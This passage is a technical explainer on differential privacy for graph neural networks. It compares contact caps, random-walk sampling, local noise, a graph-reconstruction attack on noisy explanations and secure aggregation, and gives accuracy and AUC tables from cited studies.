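All three aggregation rules work with this design. Clipping limits each gradient no matter how much the aggregate changes, so GAT's high sensitivity doesn't require extra noise. GCN must compute its degrees from the capped subgraph, because the original degrees would reveal something about the contacts that the cap removed.

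In practice, the noise made the network perform poorly. Sajadmanesh and colleagues tested a one-layer GraphSAGE trained this way, but with a sum instead of the mean and extra noise at prediction time. At ε = 8, it scored 37.2% on Facebook, 60.5% on Reddit and 27.5% on Amazon, well below the private network that ignores edges.

Later designs reduce how many gradients a person affects. *Training Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks with Random Walk Sampling* (2023) puts every node in exactly one subgraph, so changing one person's features affects at most one gradient, however many layers the model has.

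Xiang and colleagues replace the cap with a probability. At each step, their method randomly selects the people to predict, then includes each of their neighbours with probability M divided by that neighbour's number of outgoing edges. A person with many outgoing edges therefore appears about as often as anyone else, M times on average if everybody is selected. If a neighbour is also one of the people to predict, the method sets the neighbour's features to zero so that their influence in the two roles doesn't add up. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Xiang and colleagues measured with GraphSAGE.

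| Dataset | Capped, ε = 2 | Xiang and colleagues, ε = 2 | Capped, ε = 8 | Xiang and colleagues, ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 19.1 | 74.4 | 52.7 | 75.5 |
| Twitch | 2.3 | 65.8 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| Amazon | 22.1 | 76.7 | 32.0 | 82.7 |
| PubMed | 39.9 | 80.7 | 39.3 | 82.4 |
| Reddit | 35.4 | 81.0 | 62.4 | 84.4 |

The choice between GCN and GraphSAGE hardly mattered. On Amazon, at ε = 2, the method scored 77.5% with GCN and 76.7% with GraphSAGE. At ε = 8, it scored 82.6% with GCN and 82.7% with GraphSAGE. The tests did not include GAT.

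These results rely on a weaker kind of node-level privacy. Xiang and colleagues hide whether someone took part in training, but treat the full graph as fixed, so leaving a person out of training doesn't change anyone else's number of contacts. This suits a social network whose members choose whether to join a study, but it doesn't hide whether someone is on the network.

### Why a cap can leak

Enforcing a cap on contacts can itself reveal someone. Suppose the rule deletes anyone with more than ten contacts, and 100 people have exactly ten each. If a newcomer meets all of them, they all exceed the cap, so adding one person removes 100 others from the data.

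Bobocea and Smith (2026), in *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent*, solve this problem for a simpler kind of model, in which each training example belongs to a pair of people, such as an email between them. Their method replaces the sum of gradients with a function that returns the exact sum if nobody has more than D examples. For any graph, adding or removing one person changes the function's result by at most D. The function works on single numbers, so the method first rewrites each gradient as a longer vector whose entries are all small, then applies the function to each entry separately and adds noise to each result.

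Bobocea and Smith found almost the same accuracy with the stronger guarantee as with a weaker one that protects the content of people's messages but not the list of whom they write to. However, training a model with about 27,000 parameters on 50,000 Reddit edges took five hours with the stronger guarantee instead of nine minutes. The best caps on examples per person were far below the largest number anyone had, because the extra noise from a higher cap outweighed the extra data.

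The method doesn't apply directly to GNNs, where one training example involves a whole neighbourhood. Bobocea and Smith did not address examples that belong to more than two people.

### When averaging removes the noise

People can also add noise to their own features before sending them to the server. This is *local* differential privacy, and it works with any aggregation rule because further computation can't weaken the guarantee. In *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) let users choose their own privacy level, then weight neighbours according to how much noise they added. They tested GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT on six datasets and report accuracy close to that of noise-free models in several settings. Their method protects the features and each user's choice of privacy level, but the server knows every edge.

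Here the aggregation rule affects accuracy through how much of the noise it averages out. If ten neighbours each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their mean has a standard deviation of 0.32. For a GAT that puts 98% of its weight on one neighbour, the figure is 0.98. GAT, the hardest rule to protect from outside, can therefore also benefit least from noisy inputs.

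Averaging might also help an attacker. Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra (2026), in *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations*, studied a service that explains its predictions by giving each person a score for how much each feature mattered, with noise added to the scores. The attacker trains a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise step by step, to reconstruct the graph's edges from the noisy scores. An attacker who misjudged ε by 30% did almost as well as one who knew it exactly.

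Sahoo and colleagues' results don't support their claim that taking a mean averages the noise away, so that the attack recovered edges 3 to 19 points better from GraphSAGE than from GCN on every dataset. The table gives the AUC at ε = 5 for two ways of computing the scores: the gradient of the loss with respect to a person's features, and GNNExplainer, which searches for the features that best account for a prediction.

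| Graph | Gradient, GCN | Gradient, GraphSAGE | GNNExplainer, GCN | GNNExplainer, GraphSAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.836 | 0.774 |
| CiteSeer | 0.801 | 0.666 | 0.897 | 0.685 |
| PubMed | 0.573 | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.710 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 0.558 | 0.652 | 0.515 | 0.645 |
| Chameleon | 0.648 | 0.741 | 0.586 | 0.800 |
| IMDB | 0.819 | 0.755 | 0.483 | 0.751 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.570 | 0.622 | 0.512 | 0.601 |

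GCN leaked more on Cora and CiteSeer, by up to 21 points. GraphSAGE leaked more on four other graphs, and the result for IMDB depended on the type of explanation.

The proposed cause is also doubtful, because the service adds the noise after the GNN has finished averaging. GraphSAGE could make the underlying scores more informative, but it can't remove noise added later. When Sahoo and colleagues ran the attack on noisy features without any GNN or explanation, the AUC on Chameleon was still 0.636 for the version labelled GCN and 0.821 for the one labelled GraphSAGE. At least part of the gap therefore seems to come from the attacker's setup.

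The attack is a serious warning about explanations. It still did somewhat better than guessing at ε = 0.1 on the two graphs where Sahoo and colleagues tested this, and they recommend an ε of 0.5 or less. The noise protects each person's scores, but one edge can influence many people's scores, and the attacker compares all of them.

### Larger batches and secure aggregation

A client can also make its gradient less revealing by computing it on more people, because dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient then gives a blend of their data. This matters most for GraphSAGE, since GCN and GAT already blend people's data within a single node's aggregate.

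Secure aggregation blends the data of several clients in the same way. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. Say clients A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 1. The shared numbers are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C:

```
A sends   4 + 50 + 20  =   74
B sends   7 − 50 + 30  =  −13
C sends   1 − 20 − 30  =  −49
sum                    =   12  =  4 + 7 + 1
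```

The server learns the total but none of the three values. For a GNN, ten clients with five target nodes each then look to the server like one client with a batch of 50. The last layer's bias gradients likewise reveal how many nodes of each class there are across all clients, but not how many any one client holds.

Neither measure adds noise, so neither gives a guarantee. For a GCN, GRAIN's test can still pick out real people from a list of candidates if the total number of people is smaller than both the number of features and the number of hidden units. However, the server can't tell which client a recovered person belongs to.

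Both measures do reduce the noise needed for differential privacy. In DP-SGD, the noise in the sum doesn't depend on the batch size, so doubling the batch halves the noise in the average gradient. But a larger batch is more likely to include any given person, which weakens the privacy guarantee. According to *Releasing Graph Neural Networks with Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2021), running a private algorithm on a random fraction γ of the data reduces ε to roughly γε. In a GNN, the relevant fraction is larger than the share of subgraphs in the batch, because one person can appear in several subgraphs. If a batch holds 1% of the subgraphs and a person appears in 11 of them, about 10% of batches contain that person's data.

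Secure aggregation lets clients split the noise among themselves. Without it, each client must add enough noise to hide its own gradient, so with 100 clients the noise in the sum has ten times the standard deviation needed to protect it. If the server receives only the total, each client can add a hundredth of the required variance, as long as the clients don't pool what they know to subtract their shares of the noise.

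All this assumes the server follows the protocol, because a server that sends each client a differently altered model can undo secure aggregation. Secure aggregation also leaves the finished model unchanged, so a user who queries the model learns as much from its posteriors as they would without it.
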